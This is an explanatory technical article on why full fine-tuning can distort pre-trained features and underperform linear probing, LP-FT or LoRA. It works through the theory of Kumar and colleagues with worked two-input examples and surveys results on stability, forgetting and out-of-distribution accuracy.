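# Feature distortion in full fine-tuning, and why fine-tuning can fail on larger models

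## What full fine-tuning changes and what counts as failure

Full fine-tuning means further training all the weights of a neural network that has already learned from a large general dataset, using data for a new and usually much smaller task. It is the most direct way to specialise a model, and it usually improves performance on the new task. But it can also damage the abilities that made the network a good starting point, and sometimes the network that was better before fine-tuning is worse afterwards. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares two image classifiers of the same design, fine-tuned on variants of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) and tested on the other variants. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the classifier pre-trained on two billion captioned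 images from 53.5% to 16.1%, and that of the one pre-trained on 400 million from 50.2% to 19.0%.

That reversal depends on the training settings. The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into weight updates, and the learning rate scales the size of those updates. With a different optimiser and a learning rate a hundred times smaller, both classifiers lost less than three points, and the one with more pre-training stayed ahead.

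Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning does more harm to larger or better pre-trained models. Some of the disagreement is factual, but much of it arises because people use "failure" for four different outcomes and "larger" or "stronger" for three different properties of a model.

### Features, heads and ways of training them

In pre-training, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus, while CLIP, the type of image model in the example above, learns to match pictures with captions. The base model is the network at the end of this stage, before any training on the new task. Pre-training uses far more data than fine-tuning. Leading language models now have more than a trillion weights and have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments), according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 write-up of fine-tuning experiments by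 the AI company Thinking Machines.

It helps to cut the network in two just before its last layer. Everything up to the cut turns an input x into a list of numbers g(x), the features. The last layer, called the head, turns the features into an answer. In the simplest case the head is a list of weights v, one per feature, and the output is the weighted sum

f(x) = vᵀg(x).

A classifier has one such list for each class. ResNet-50, a common image network with roughly 25 million weights, computes 2,048 features per image, so a new head for a ten-class task has only about 20,000 weights. That head usually starts out random, because the base model was not trained to choose among those ten classes. Language models are often an exception, because if the new task is still to write text, the pre-trained head already suits it and the developer keeps it.

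Linear probing trains the head and freezes the rest of the network, so g(x) stays exactly as it was after pre-training. Full fine-tuning trains the head and everything below it, usually with one learning rate for all layers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the starting weights as Φ₀ and the final weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has weights. The procedure doesn't specify which weights should stay unchanged.

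LP-FT first finds a head by linear probing, then fully fine-tunes the network from that head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, recommended it as a remedy for what they call feature distortion. In feature distortion, full fine-tuning changes the features in the directions that the fine-tuning data covers but not in others, so one head no longer suits both. They derive the effect for a simple linear network, where starting from a random head causes much of the distortion. But in experiments with small two-layer networks, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that LP-FT's second stage distorted the features about as much as ordinary full fine-tuning did.

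Parameter-efficient fine-tuning covers the ground between probing and full fine-tuning. These methods train a small number of weights, often spread through the whole network, and freeze the rest of the base model. The leading one is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a frozen weight matrix W₀, LoRA adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user picks the rank r, which is normally far smaller than d and k. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the number that full fine-tuning would train.

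Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the product BA is zero and the adapted network initially computes exactly what the base model does. In practice a constant also multiplies BA, which affects how fast the adaptation proceeds. A rank-16 update can change the matrix's response to at most 16 independent input directions, and it leaves the response to every direction perpendicular to them unchanged. The entries of B and A can still grow, so low rank doesn't limit the size of the change. Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to save memory and storage, not to protect the base model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

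### What the tests compare

After fine-tuning, researchers test the model on examples it has not seen. An in-distribution test draws them from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and an out-of-distribution test draws them from a different source while keeping the task the same. Kumar and colleagues trained on sketches of everyday objects and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same categories. They also trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. In another case, the class "bear" meant black bears and sloth bears in training but brown bears and polar bears in the test. The two sources can differ a lot or very little, and some out-of-distribution sets are near copies of the original dataset.

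Zero-shot accuracy is the base model's accuracy on a task before any training on that task. A language model can answer questions directly, and CLIP can classify an image by picking the closest match among short captions that contain the class names. A base model that needs a new random head has no meaningful zero-shot accuracy, so the natural baseline is linear probing, which trains only the head and keeps the features frozen. Results from different studies are hard to compare partly because some measure the drop from zero-shot accuracy and others measure the gap to linear probing.

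### Four outcomes that share a name

Sometimes training does not converge. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, repeatedly fine-tuned the large version of BERT, an early language model from Google, changing only the random seed between runs. They count a run as failed if it ends no more accurate than a classifier that always gives the most common answer. On RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the failed runs did not learn even their training examples. Their training loss stayed near −ln(1/2), about 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both answers equal probability. The failed models had also become worse at predicting ordinary text, so they would also have failed a test for lost abilities. Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless trace the failure to optimisation, because the gradients, which determine how each weight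 is updated, were close to zero in the lower layers. Smaller steps early in training made the runs much more stable, as did longer training at a lower learning rate.

The problem persists. In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, Bui and Wang (2026) fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-weight successor to BERT, using ten seeds per task. On COPA, a small two-choice reasoning test, accuracy averaged 74.7% with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. Bui and Wang distinguish a collapsed state, in which the model predicts the same label for every input, from a degenerate solution, in which its predictions vary but it has learned no useful boundary between the classes.

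A run can also fit its training data and still leave the model worse at the target task than a simpler baseline. On the sketches, Kumar and colleagues got 84.5% in-distribution accuracy from full fine-tuning and 89.4% from linear probing. They suggest that the training set, at around 20,000 images, was too small; full fine-tuning did better on their other five datasets. Losing to the zero-shot model is a worse failure than losing to a probe trained on the same examples, because it means that training on the task made the model worse at it. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (Nair and Tao, 2026) found this with SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million weights. Its accuracy on the maths problems it trained on fell from 11.5% to 9.2% after full fine-tuning but rose to 14.8% with LoRA. Nair and Tao tried only one learning rate for each method, so a poor setting may account for some of the gap. *When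 Fine-Tuning Fails* (2025) reports that on MS MARCO, a large benchmark for ranking search results, every fine-tuned variant, full or LoRA, ended below the base model, including those that had trained smoothly.

Fine-tuning can also produce a model that does well on the target task but badly on shifted versions of it, and feature distortion is a theory about this failure in particular. Across the datasets of Kumar and colleagues, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution and 59.3% out-of-distribution, while probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. The in-distribution results alone would therefore favor full fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues also study performance on shifted data, but they measure the change from the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. The two comparisons can disagree, because full fine-tuning may improve on the model's zero-shot accuracy on shifted data and still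 do worse than probing.

The last outcome is forgetting, a fall in performance on tasks that the base model could already do and that have little to do with the new one. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared eight popular coding models with the general models they came from. Average scores rose from 20.1 to 55.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but fell from 95.9 to 62.2 on CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, and from 75.0 to 45.1 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Tang and colleagues also trained models to estimate the nutritional content of meals, and one of them replied to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. They downloaded the coding models ready-made, so those scores show how much supervised fine-tuning in general can reduce other abilities, but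 do not isolate the effect of training every weight.

How much forgetting a study finds depends on how it measures forgetting. An average can hide losses behind gains, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counts the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it, with a correction for lucky guesses. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting more broadly, as any systematic drift that makes a model less useful, including changes in its default behavior. After training on legal text, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.4% lower on multilingual robustness, but a standard knowledge test alone would not have shown any forgetting, because the model scored 0.4% higher on it.

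These outcomes can occur together, but they need different explanations. If the training loss never falls, better features will not help until the optimiser works. A more stable optimiser may change little if the training loss is already low and the model does poorly only on the shifted test.

### Three meanings of "larger" and "stronger"

A model can be larger in the sense of having more weights. Mosbach and colleagues saw unstable runs with the large version of BERT and none with the base version, which fits the idea that size makes fine-tuning riskier. Nair and Tao found the opposite pattern. Full fine-tuning hurt the target task in their two smallest models, SmolLM2 with 135 and 360 million weights, and helped in models with half a billion to two billion. These findings are compatible because the BERT runs failed to converge, whereas the SmolLM2 result concerns final accuracy relative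 to zero-shot. Nair and Tao's five models also come from four families that differ in much besides size.

A model can instead have more pre-training but the same number of weights, which is how the two classifiers in the opening example differ. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same language model taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training, and found that longer pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Fine-tuning is stable in this sense if a small disturbance early in the run does not lead to a different solution. Stability is therefore distinct from accuracy, since two different solutions can be equally accurate.

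The third sense of "stronger" is higher accuracy before fine-tuning, measured as zero-shot accuracy where the model has one. The number of weights, the amount of pre-training data and starting accuracy tend to rise together across released models, so their effects are easy to confuse, and a study that varies one does not settle what the other two do. A model that starts higher has further to fall, but a comparison by Hwang and colleagues is evidence that starting accuracy is not the full explanation. Two of their image models had the same architecture and similar starting accuracy on the shifted test sets, at roughly 58% and 61%. After full fine-tuning at the same settings, the first lost 5.5 points and the second lost 38. The three-point difference in starting accuracy is too small to explain that gap. The amount of pre-training data or the kind of training could explain it, since the first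 model had learned from 14 million labelled images and the second from 400 million captioned ones.

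## Theory: why training every layer distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain feature distortion with a network small enough to analyse on paper. It has two linear layers and a single output:

f(x) = vᵀBx.

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B has k rows and d columns and turns x into k features, so Bx replaces g(x), and v is the head as before. There is no non-linearity between the layers, so the network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights w = Bᵀv, and a single layer could compute the same functions. The extra layer changes how the network learns, because gradient descent on v and B together takes a different path from gradient descent on w and can end at a different solution.

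The correct answers come from a network of the same form, y = v\*ᵀB\*x. Pre-training supplies features B₀ close to B\*, while the head v₀ starts at zero or at random. The fine-tuning inputs span only m of the d input dimensions. Kumar and colleagues suggest typical sizes of 10,000 for d, 5,000 for m and 100 for k. The out-of-distribution inputs lie partly outside the space the fine-tuning inputs span. Many settings of v and B fit the training data perfectly but disagree outside that space, so the result depends on where training starts and which path it takes.

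### Features move only where there is data

Take one training example with target y, and write r = vᵀBx − y for the network's error on it. The loss is r², and its gradient with respect to B is

∂r²/∂B = 2r v xᵀ.

Here v xᵀ is a matrix with the same shape as B, whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢxⱼ. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this matrix from B. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then xᵀu = 0, so multiplying the gradient by u gives 2r v (xᵀu) = 0. The same holds for the sum over all examples, so Bu keeps its pre-trained value however long training lasts. For directions in the span of the training inputs, the gradient is generally not zero while errors remain, so the features change. The output for u can still change even though Bu does not, because the head changes and applies to every input.

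Kumar and colleagues let the training step size shrink towards zero, so overly large steps do not cause the distortion in their model. This distinguishes it from the instability that high sharpness can cause. However, the exact result depends on plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual kind of optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates can also move the weights in directions that the data does not cover.

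### The balance between head and features

The gradient with respect to the head is 2r Bx. With very small steps, both vvᵀ and BBᵀ therefore change at the same rate, −2r(Bx vᵀ + v xᵀBᵀ) for each example, and their difference

vvᵀ − BBᵀ

stays at its initial value throughout training. With a single feature this says that v² minus the squared length of B is constant. The head cannot grow in size unless the features grow too, and the features can grow only in the directions that the data covers.

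For example, with two inputs and one feature, B is a pair of numbers (b₁, b₂) and the head is a single number v. Suppose the pre-trained features are perfect, B₀ = (0.6, 0.8), and the true head is 2, so the correct function is 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂. All the training inputs lie along the first axis.

Linear probing keeps B₀ fixed and solves 0.6v = 1.2 for the head v. The solution, v = 2, gives weights of (1.2, 1.6), which are correct on both axes.

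Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 leaves b₂ at 0.8, because no training input has a component along the second axis. The balance fixes v² − b₁² at 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. Training stops when vb₁ = 1.2. Substituting b₁ = 1.2/v gives v⁴ + 0.36v² − 1.44 = 0, so v² ≈ 1.033, v ≈ 1.02 and b₁ ≈ 1.18. The network fits the training data perfectly, but on the second axis it predicts 0.8 × 1.02 ≈ 0.81 instead of 1.6. Because b₁ has almost doubled and b₂ hasn't changed, fitting the first axis now requires a head of 1.02, while fitting the second still requires a head of 2.

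The same two equations give the result for any other starting head:

| Starting head | Final head v | Final b₁ | Prediction on the second axis (correct: 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 0.40 | 2.37 |
| −1 | −1.25 | −0.96 | −1.00 |

All five networks end with zero training error. Training does little damage when the head starts close to the right value, and if the head starts at exactly 2, there is no error to correct, so the weights don't change. Starting from −1 is worse than starting from 0 because the head stays negative and the feature changes sign along the first axis instead, which leaves predictions on the second axis with the wrong sign.

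### A lower bound on the error

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues generalises the example to many inputs and features. The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that at some moment in training the network predicts well everywhere. Outside the span of the data, the features still have their pre-trained values, so good predictions there require a head close to v\*. If predictions inside the span are also good, the combination of features given by v\* must be nearly the same as before training. By the balance, the head's overlap with v\* must then have barely changed either, apart from its sign. But a head that started at zero or in a random direction had the wrong overlap to begin with, so the network must predict badly somewhere, inside the span or outside it.

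The theorem turns this into a minimum for the mean squared error on out-of-distribution data, L:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

- **ε is the feature error**, the distance between B₀ and B\* after rotating one to match the other as well as possible.
- **φ is the head alignment error**, defined by φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|. It measures how far the starting head is from the right one.
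- **θ is the angle to the data**, or more exactly the largest angle between the directions that the features respond to and the directions that the training data leaves out.
- **σ describes the test data**: it is the mean squared size of the test inputs in the direction where they are smallest.
- **‖w\*‖ is the length of the true weights**, w\* = B\*ᵀv\*.

The minus sign in front of ε looks odd because it makes the bound weaker when the features are worse. Kumar and colleagues would have preferred a plus sign but could not rule out that the errors from pre-training and fine-tuning cancel, which they think is unlikely. If ε is large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem provides no information.

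A zero head makes φ equal to ‖v\*‖². Random heads rarely make φ much smaller, because a random direction is unlikely to have the right overlap with v\*, whatever the spread of the random values. But φ doesn't depend on the sign of the head, so the real error can be much larger than the bound. In the example, a starting head of −2 gives φ = 0 and a bound of zero, but after full fine-tuning from there, the model predicts −1.6 on the second axis instead of 1.6.

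The cosine must be positive, which means that every combination of features must respond to something outside the training data. In the example, it is 0.8. If the training inputs fill the whole input space, there are no uncovered directions and the theorem does not apply. With a zero head and test inputs that have a mean square of 1 along each axis, the bound is 0.8 × 4/9 ≈ 0.36, while the actual root-mean-square error at the end of training is 0.79. The proof drops constant factors, so the formula is a better guide to what the error depends on than to its size.

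The number of weights does not appear in the formula. The nearest thing to model size is k, the number of features, and a larger k lowers the bound through both the factor 1/√k and the angle. When the training data spans a random m-dimensional space, the cosine of the angle is at least roughly (√(d − m) − √k)/√d, or about 0.61 for the typical sizes above. The theorem does not show that larger models distort less, because a lower minimum does not imply a lower error, but it also gives no reason to expect more distortion from more weights.

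### Better features and the gap to probing

By Theorem 3.5, the ratio of linear probing's out-of-distribution error to full fine-tuning's approaches zero as B₀ approaches B\*. Probing's root-mean-square error is at most a constant times ε, so it falls to zero as the features become perfect. Full fine-tuning still has a minimum error at ε = 0, because that minimum comes from the head. The theorem requires the training data to cover part of every feature direction, since probing cannot find the right weight for a feature that does not vary in that data.

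On in-distribution data, by contrast, Kumar and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning has lower error than linear probing if the pretrained features are imperfect and fine-tuning converges. In general, no head on top of imperfect features fits the training data exactly, but full fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does.

They expect the out-of-distribution gap to matter more as pre-training improves. The theorem supports this as a statement about full fine-tuning compared with probing. It is easy to read it as a stronger claim, that a better base model ends up worse after full fine-tuning, and the theorem does not show that. The two-input example can go either way. Keep the correct function at 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂, start from a head of 0, and vary only the pre-trained features:

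| Pre-trained features | Probing, second axis | Full fine-tuning, second axis |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| (0.6, 0.8), perfect | 1.60 | 0.81 |
| (0.3, 0.954) | 3.82 | 1.03 |

Moving from (0.8, 0.6) to perfect features improves both methods, and the gap between their errors widens from 0.32 to 0.79 only because probing improves more. Moving from (0.3, 0.954) to perfect features makes full fine-tuning worse. Its prediction falls from 1.03 to 0.81, further from the correct answer of 1.6. The flawed features put too much weight on the second axis and full fine-tuning puts too little on it, so the two errors partly cancel, as the minus sign allows. Full fine-tuning beats probing by a wide margin with these flawed features, so the advantage of probing depends on good features.

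### Early stopping and LP-FT

The bound holds at every moment of training, so in this model, stopping sooner does not solve full fine-tuning's failure on shifted data. In the example, starting from a head of 0, v rises steadily from 0 to 1.02, so the prediction on the second axis rises from 0 to 0.81, its best value. The head and the features change together from the first step, so the head is never right while the features are still intact.

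LP-FT creates that phase deliberately. Proposition 3.7 shows that, with perfect features, full fine-tuning from a random head has positive out-of-distribution error throughout training, while fine-tuning from the head that probing finds always has zero error. The zero-error result is modest, because probing already gets everything right when the features are perfect, so fine-tuning has no errors to learn from and changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues describe the proposition as a first cut.

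LP-FT has no guarantee when the features are imperfect, which is the case that matters in practice. Probing then leaves some training error, and the second stage changes both layers to remove it, but no general formula describes the path they take. The row for a starting head of 1.8 suggests that the damage should be small when the probed head is nearly right, but one example doesn't prove this.

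Giving the head a higher learning rate than the features has a similar effect. If the head learns 100 times faster, the conserved quantity in the example becomes v² − 100b₁². Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 then ends at v ≈ 1.91 and predicts 1.52 on the second axis, much closer to 1.6 than the 0.81 it predicts with equal rates.

### The size of the head

Real networks are not linear, and most classifiers train on a different loss. In 2024, Tomihari and Sato, in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to deep classifiers by means of an approximation. They assume that training moves the weights so little that the network's outputs respond to the change in a straight line, and they treat fine-tuning as a single pass over the data. This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, regime. The change in the features of an input x is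 then

η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

Here η is the learning rate and V₀ is the starting head, with one row per class. The kernel K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a step on training example xᵢ moves the features of x, and δᵢ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. A head that already predicts well makes δᵢ small, so the features move less, which is one effect of δᵢ that Kumar and colleagues also describe.

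In the formula, the movement of the features also depends on the head's norm, or overall size. The resulting change in the outputs contains V₀ twice, as V₀ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ. Doubling the head therefore doubles the movement of the features at each step but quadruples the resulting change in the outputs. With a larger head, the features move less for a given change in the outputs.

Probing produces large heads. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Once a head gets most examples right, scaling it up lowers the loss further. In full fine-tuning, changes to the features also lower the loss, so the head grows less. Tomihari and Sato measured how much the head grew and how far the features moved in RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large. On RTE, the sentence-pair task on which BERT runs failed, probing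 raised the norm of the head from 0.78 to 31, whereas full fine-tuning left it at 0.78. The features moved a distance of 21.6 in full fine-tuning and 4.7 in LP-FT. On CB, another task about what one text implies about another, the distances were 22.1 and 12.0.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the head's norm, because the probed head is also more accurate and Tomihari and Sato tuned the learning rate for LP-FT's second stage. They isolated it in a further test by rescaling the head just before fine-tuning began. Heads with larger norms almost always led to smaller feature changes.

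A large head is harmful under some losses. In the two-input example, which uses squared error, a head of 3 leads the network to predict 2.37 instead of 1.6. Scaling up a classifier's head doesn't change which class it predicts, but it makes the probabilities overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64% after LP-FT and 53% after full fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a suitable constant after training reduced these gaps to 14% and 26%, respectively.

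Tomihari and Sato recover the result that features stay fixed outside the span of the data, but only for the linear network. In a deep network, K(x, xᵢ) need not be zero for an input unlike any in the training set, so that input's features can move too. Distortion then means only that features move by different amounts for different inputs, which is a weaker claim than the one Kumar and colleagues prove. The approximation is also doubtful when features move far, as they do in full fine-tuning here.

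They apply the same approximation to LoRA in the two-layer linear model. With high probability, LoRA's changes to the features affect the outputs in nearly the same way as full fine-tuning's, scaled by a constant that depends on the rank and the initial random values. This suggests that LoRA changes the features in much the same pattern as full fine-tuning, but by a different amount. The proof covers only one pass over the data, so it doesn't show that the two methods reach similar solutions.

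### Tasks that need a new feature

The analysis of LP-FT by Kumar and colleagues assumes that pre-training has already found every feature the task needs. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* drops that assumption. In its setup, the correct answers come from m + 1 features, each a weighted sum of the inputs with negative results replaced by zero. The base model has learned m of them exactly. It also has one spare feature, with tiny weights that point in a random direction, which fine-tuning must turn into the missing one. Probing cannot do this because it never changes a feature.

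The paper's theorem concerns an extreme form of the faster head, in which the head refits completely after every small change in the features. Each feature then keeps its length and only rotates, at a speed inversely proportional to its squared length. The tiny spare feature therefore turns much faster than the others and aligns with the missing direction while the pre-trained features stay almost still. The number of examples needed is proportional to the input dimension d and does not depend on m, whereas learning all the features from scratch would require a number that grows at least as fast as m times d. The proof needs perpendicular features of equal length, inputs drawn from a normal distribution, and a d that is large compared with m².

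LP-FT does less well in this setting because of the head that probing finds. The outputs of the existing features correlate with the output of the missing one, since none of them is ever negative. Probing therefore raises the weights of the existing features to make up for part of the missing output. With unlimited data and a spare feature perpendicular to all the others, each weight is 1 + 1/(π + m) instead of 1, which is about 4% too high for m = 20. As the spare feature learns to supply the missing output, these weights have to come back down. The head and the features learn at the same rate in LP-FT's second stage, so the features also move during this correction. According to the paper, LP-FT delays distortion but does not prevent it.

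That conclusion is compatible with Proposition 3.7, which assumes that nothing is missing. It has weaker support than the main theorem, because it rests on this argument and on simulations. In the main simulation, with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well at first and then deteriorated on test data. Distortion here is the error that remains after fitting a new head to the old task. Training with a much faster head caused almost none of the distortion that full fine-tuning and LP-FT caused. A correction of 4% seems small next to the damage from LP-FT. Ordinary overfitting may explain much of that damage, because the network has 10,500 weights below the head and only 4,000 examples to fit.

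The simulation also included a method that penalises the distance between the features' weights and their pre-trained values. It preserved the features about as well as the fast head did, although both methods needed many more passes over the data than LP-FT to reach their best results. Such a penalty suits a task in which the old features are exactly right, but it could hinder learning if the new task required small changes to them.

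### Language models that keep their output layer

When a language model keeps its pre-trained head, the main source of error in the theorem of Kumar and colleagues disappears. If the old head suits the new task, φ is small and the bound may be too weak to guarantee any damage, as when the head in the example starts near 2. The gradient argument still holds in their linear model, so errors on the training data still move the features in the directions that the data covers. How much harm this does is an open question, since the theorem gives only a minimum for the damage.

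Tomihari and Sato's formula suggests that keeping the output layer should help, at least when the base model already gives the new text a high probability, which makes δᵢ small. Their experiments don't test this because they use new classification heads. The argument about missing features applies more easily, because LP-FT starts from the best head available for the existing features and still has to change them. But nobody knows how closely a language model resembles a set of perfect features with one missing.

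Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analyse a case with no new head. They study a single layer of attention, the mechanism through which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. Query and key matrices determine how strongly positions interact, and a value matrix determines what passes between them. To make the layer solvable, they use a linear version and merge the query and key matrices into one.

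Each pre-training prompt gives the layer n example pairs (x, y), which follow a linear rule y = θᵀx plus noise, and a new x whose y it must predict. The rule is random and differs from prompt to prompt, so the layer learns to infer it from the examples. Without examples, it predicts zero, the average over all rules. Fine-tuning then trains the layer on one particular rule, θ₀, using prompts that contain no examples. This is a simple model of the common practice of fine-tuning a language model to do a task without examples in the prompt.

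For a prompt that consists of x alone, the layer's prediction is

(aᵀx)(q + xᵀQx),

where a comes from the value matrix, and q and Q come from the merged query-key matrix. To predict θ₀ᵀx for every x, the second factor must not depend on x. But pre-training had set Q to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is what allowed the layer to learn from examples, and with that Q the second factor does vary with x. An exact fit is therefore impossible unless training removes it. In the solution that Lee and colleagues give for full fine-tuning, Q is zero and q times a equals θ₀.

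This layer predicts perfectly, up to the noise, when the prompt has no examples. With n examples, it averages over all positions with equal weight, so the contribution of the new x shrinks by a factor of n + 1. As n grows, the prediction approaches zero whatever the rule is, and the layer does no better than always answering zero, even on θ₀, the rule it was fine-tuned on.

Training only the value matrix avoids most of the damage because Q doesn't change, but the fit without examples is imperfect. If errors exclude noise and are scaled so that always answering zero on θ₀ gives an error of 1, the error without examples is 2/(d + 4). With unlimited examples, it is 1/(d + 4)² for every rule, provided that one free constant in the solution has a suitable value. For d = 5, these errors are 0.22 and 0.012, compared with 0 and 1 for full fine-tuning.

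The theorem describes weights that minimise the loss but does not prove that training reaches them. When Lee and colleagues trained such layers with d = 5, the errors matched the predicted curves. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights, on the humanities questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Full fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy when the prompt contained no examples but lowered it when the prompt contained seven. Training only the value matrices produced a similar gain without examples and preserved the accuracy with seven. The model had probably already been trained to follow instructions, so it is an imperfect match for the pre-trained layer in the theory.

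The result shows that full fine-tuning can do harm without a random head, but by a different mechanism from feature distortion. Training removes a component of the attention layer that the new task does not need but other uses of the model depend on, which is closer to forgetting. Adding prompts with examples to the fine-tuning data only partly helps. When Lee and colleagues did this while training Qwen's value matrices, the model's accuracy when given examples in the prompt rose on humanities questions but fell on science and mathematics.

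## Experiments that compare full fine-tuning with a frozen network

The most direct way to test whether full fine-tuning does harm is to take two copies of a base model, fully fine-tune one, train only a head on the other, and compare their accuracy. If the frozen copy does better on shifted data, training the lower layers did more harm than good on that data. Unlike the theory, this test doesn't assume linear layers or tiny steps. But it measures only accuracy, not changes in the features, and the two training procedures usually differ in other ways besides which weights they change.

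### Six tasks and ten shifted test sets

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a frozen network on six image classification tasks, with ten out-of-distribution test sets in total. They chose base models whose pre-training suited the task. They used a ResNet-50 pre-trained with MoCo-v2 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and for Living-17 and Entity-30 (both built from ImageNet categories). MoCo-v2 needs no labels and trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph. For FMoW (satellite images), they used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on unlabelled satellite images, and for DomainNet (sketches), one pre-trained on CLIP's captioned images. For ImageNet, they used a CLIP vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

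For full fine-tuning, the researchers tried six learning rates and chose the rate and stopping point that gave the highest accuracy on held-out in-distribution images. For probing, they fitted a regularised logistic regression to the frozen features and chose the regularisation strength the same way. They ran each setting three times, except on ImageNet, where they tried three learning rates once each. They made these choices without using the shifted data, like a developer who doesn't know what shift to expect.

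| Shifted test set | Base model | Full fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: photographs, clip art, paintings | CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.5 | 79.7 | −24.2 |
| ImageNet-R: art and other renditions | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.4 | 70.6 | −18.2 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that fool classifiers | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 27.8 | 45.7 | −17.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 40.5 | 46.4 | −5.9 |
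| FMoW: Africa and Europe | Satellite ResNet-50 | 32.0 | 36.6 | −4.6 |
| Living-17: new kinds of each animal | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 77.8 | 82.2 | −4.4 |
| STL: other photographs of CIFAR-10 classes | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 82.4 | 85.1 | −2.7 |
| Entity-30: new kinds of each object | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 63.2 | −2.5 |
| ImageNetV2: a replica of ImageNet | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 71.5 | 69.7 | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1: a replica of CIFAR-10 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 92.3 | 82.7 | +9.6 |
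| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 | −6.9 |

LP-FT had the best average on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. It averaged 85.7% in-distribution, compared with 85.1% for full fine-tuning and 82.9% for probing, and 68.9% out-of-distribution.

The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, fit the theory. Both were attempts to repeat the original collection procedure, so few of their images should lie in directions absent from the training data. Full fine-tuning then keeps its in-distribution advantage.

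Most of the average gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other seven test sets, the gap averages only 1.2 points. All three large gaps involve CLIP models, which may not be a coincidence. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the MoCo-v2 network on Living-17 with a CLIP network of the same architecture, the gap grew from 4.4 to 11.3 points, with full fine-tuning at 67.3% and probing at 78.6%. Probing the CLIP features gave lower accuracy than probing the MoCo-v2 features, so the CLIP features were not better for this task. The kind of pre-training therefore seems to affect how far full fine-tuning falls behind probing, separately from the quality of the features.

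On DomainNet, the extreme case, full fine-tuning lost to probing on all three kinds of shifted image, by 32 points on photographs, 24 on paintings and 16 on clip art. Kumar and colleagues blame the small training set for full fine-tuning's loss on the sketches themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because LP-FT trained every weight on the same sketches and beat both methods, with 91.6% accuracy. The starting head, or the smaller feature changes that result from it, must matter too.

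### Choosing the stopping point on shifted data

The theory predicts that stopping early will not be enough to fix full fine-tuning's poor performance on shifted data. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for full fine-tuning, and the regularisation for probing. Full fine-tuning's average accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, still well below the 67.1% for probing.

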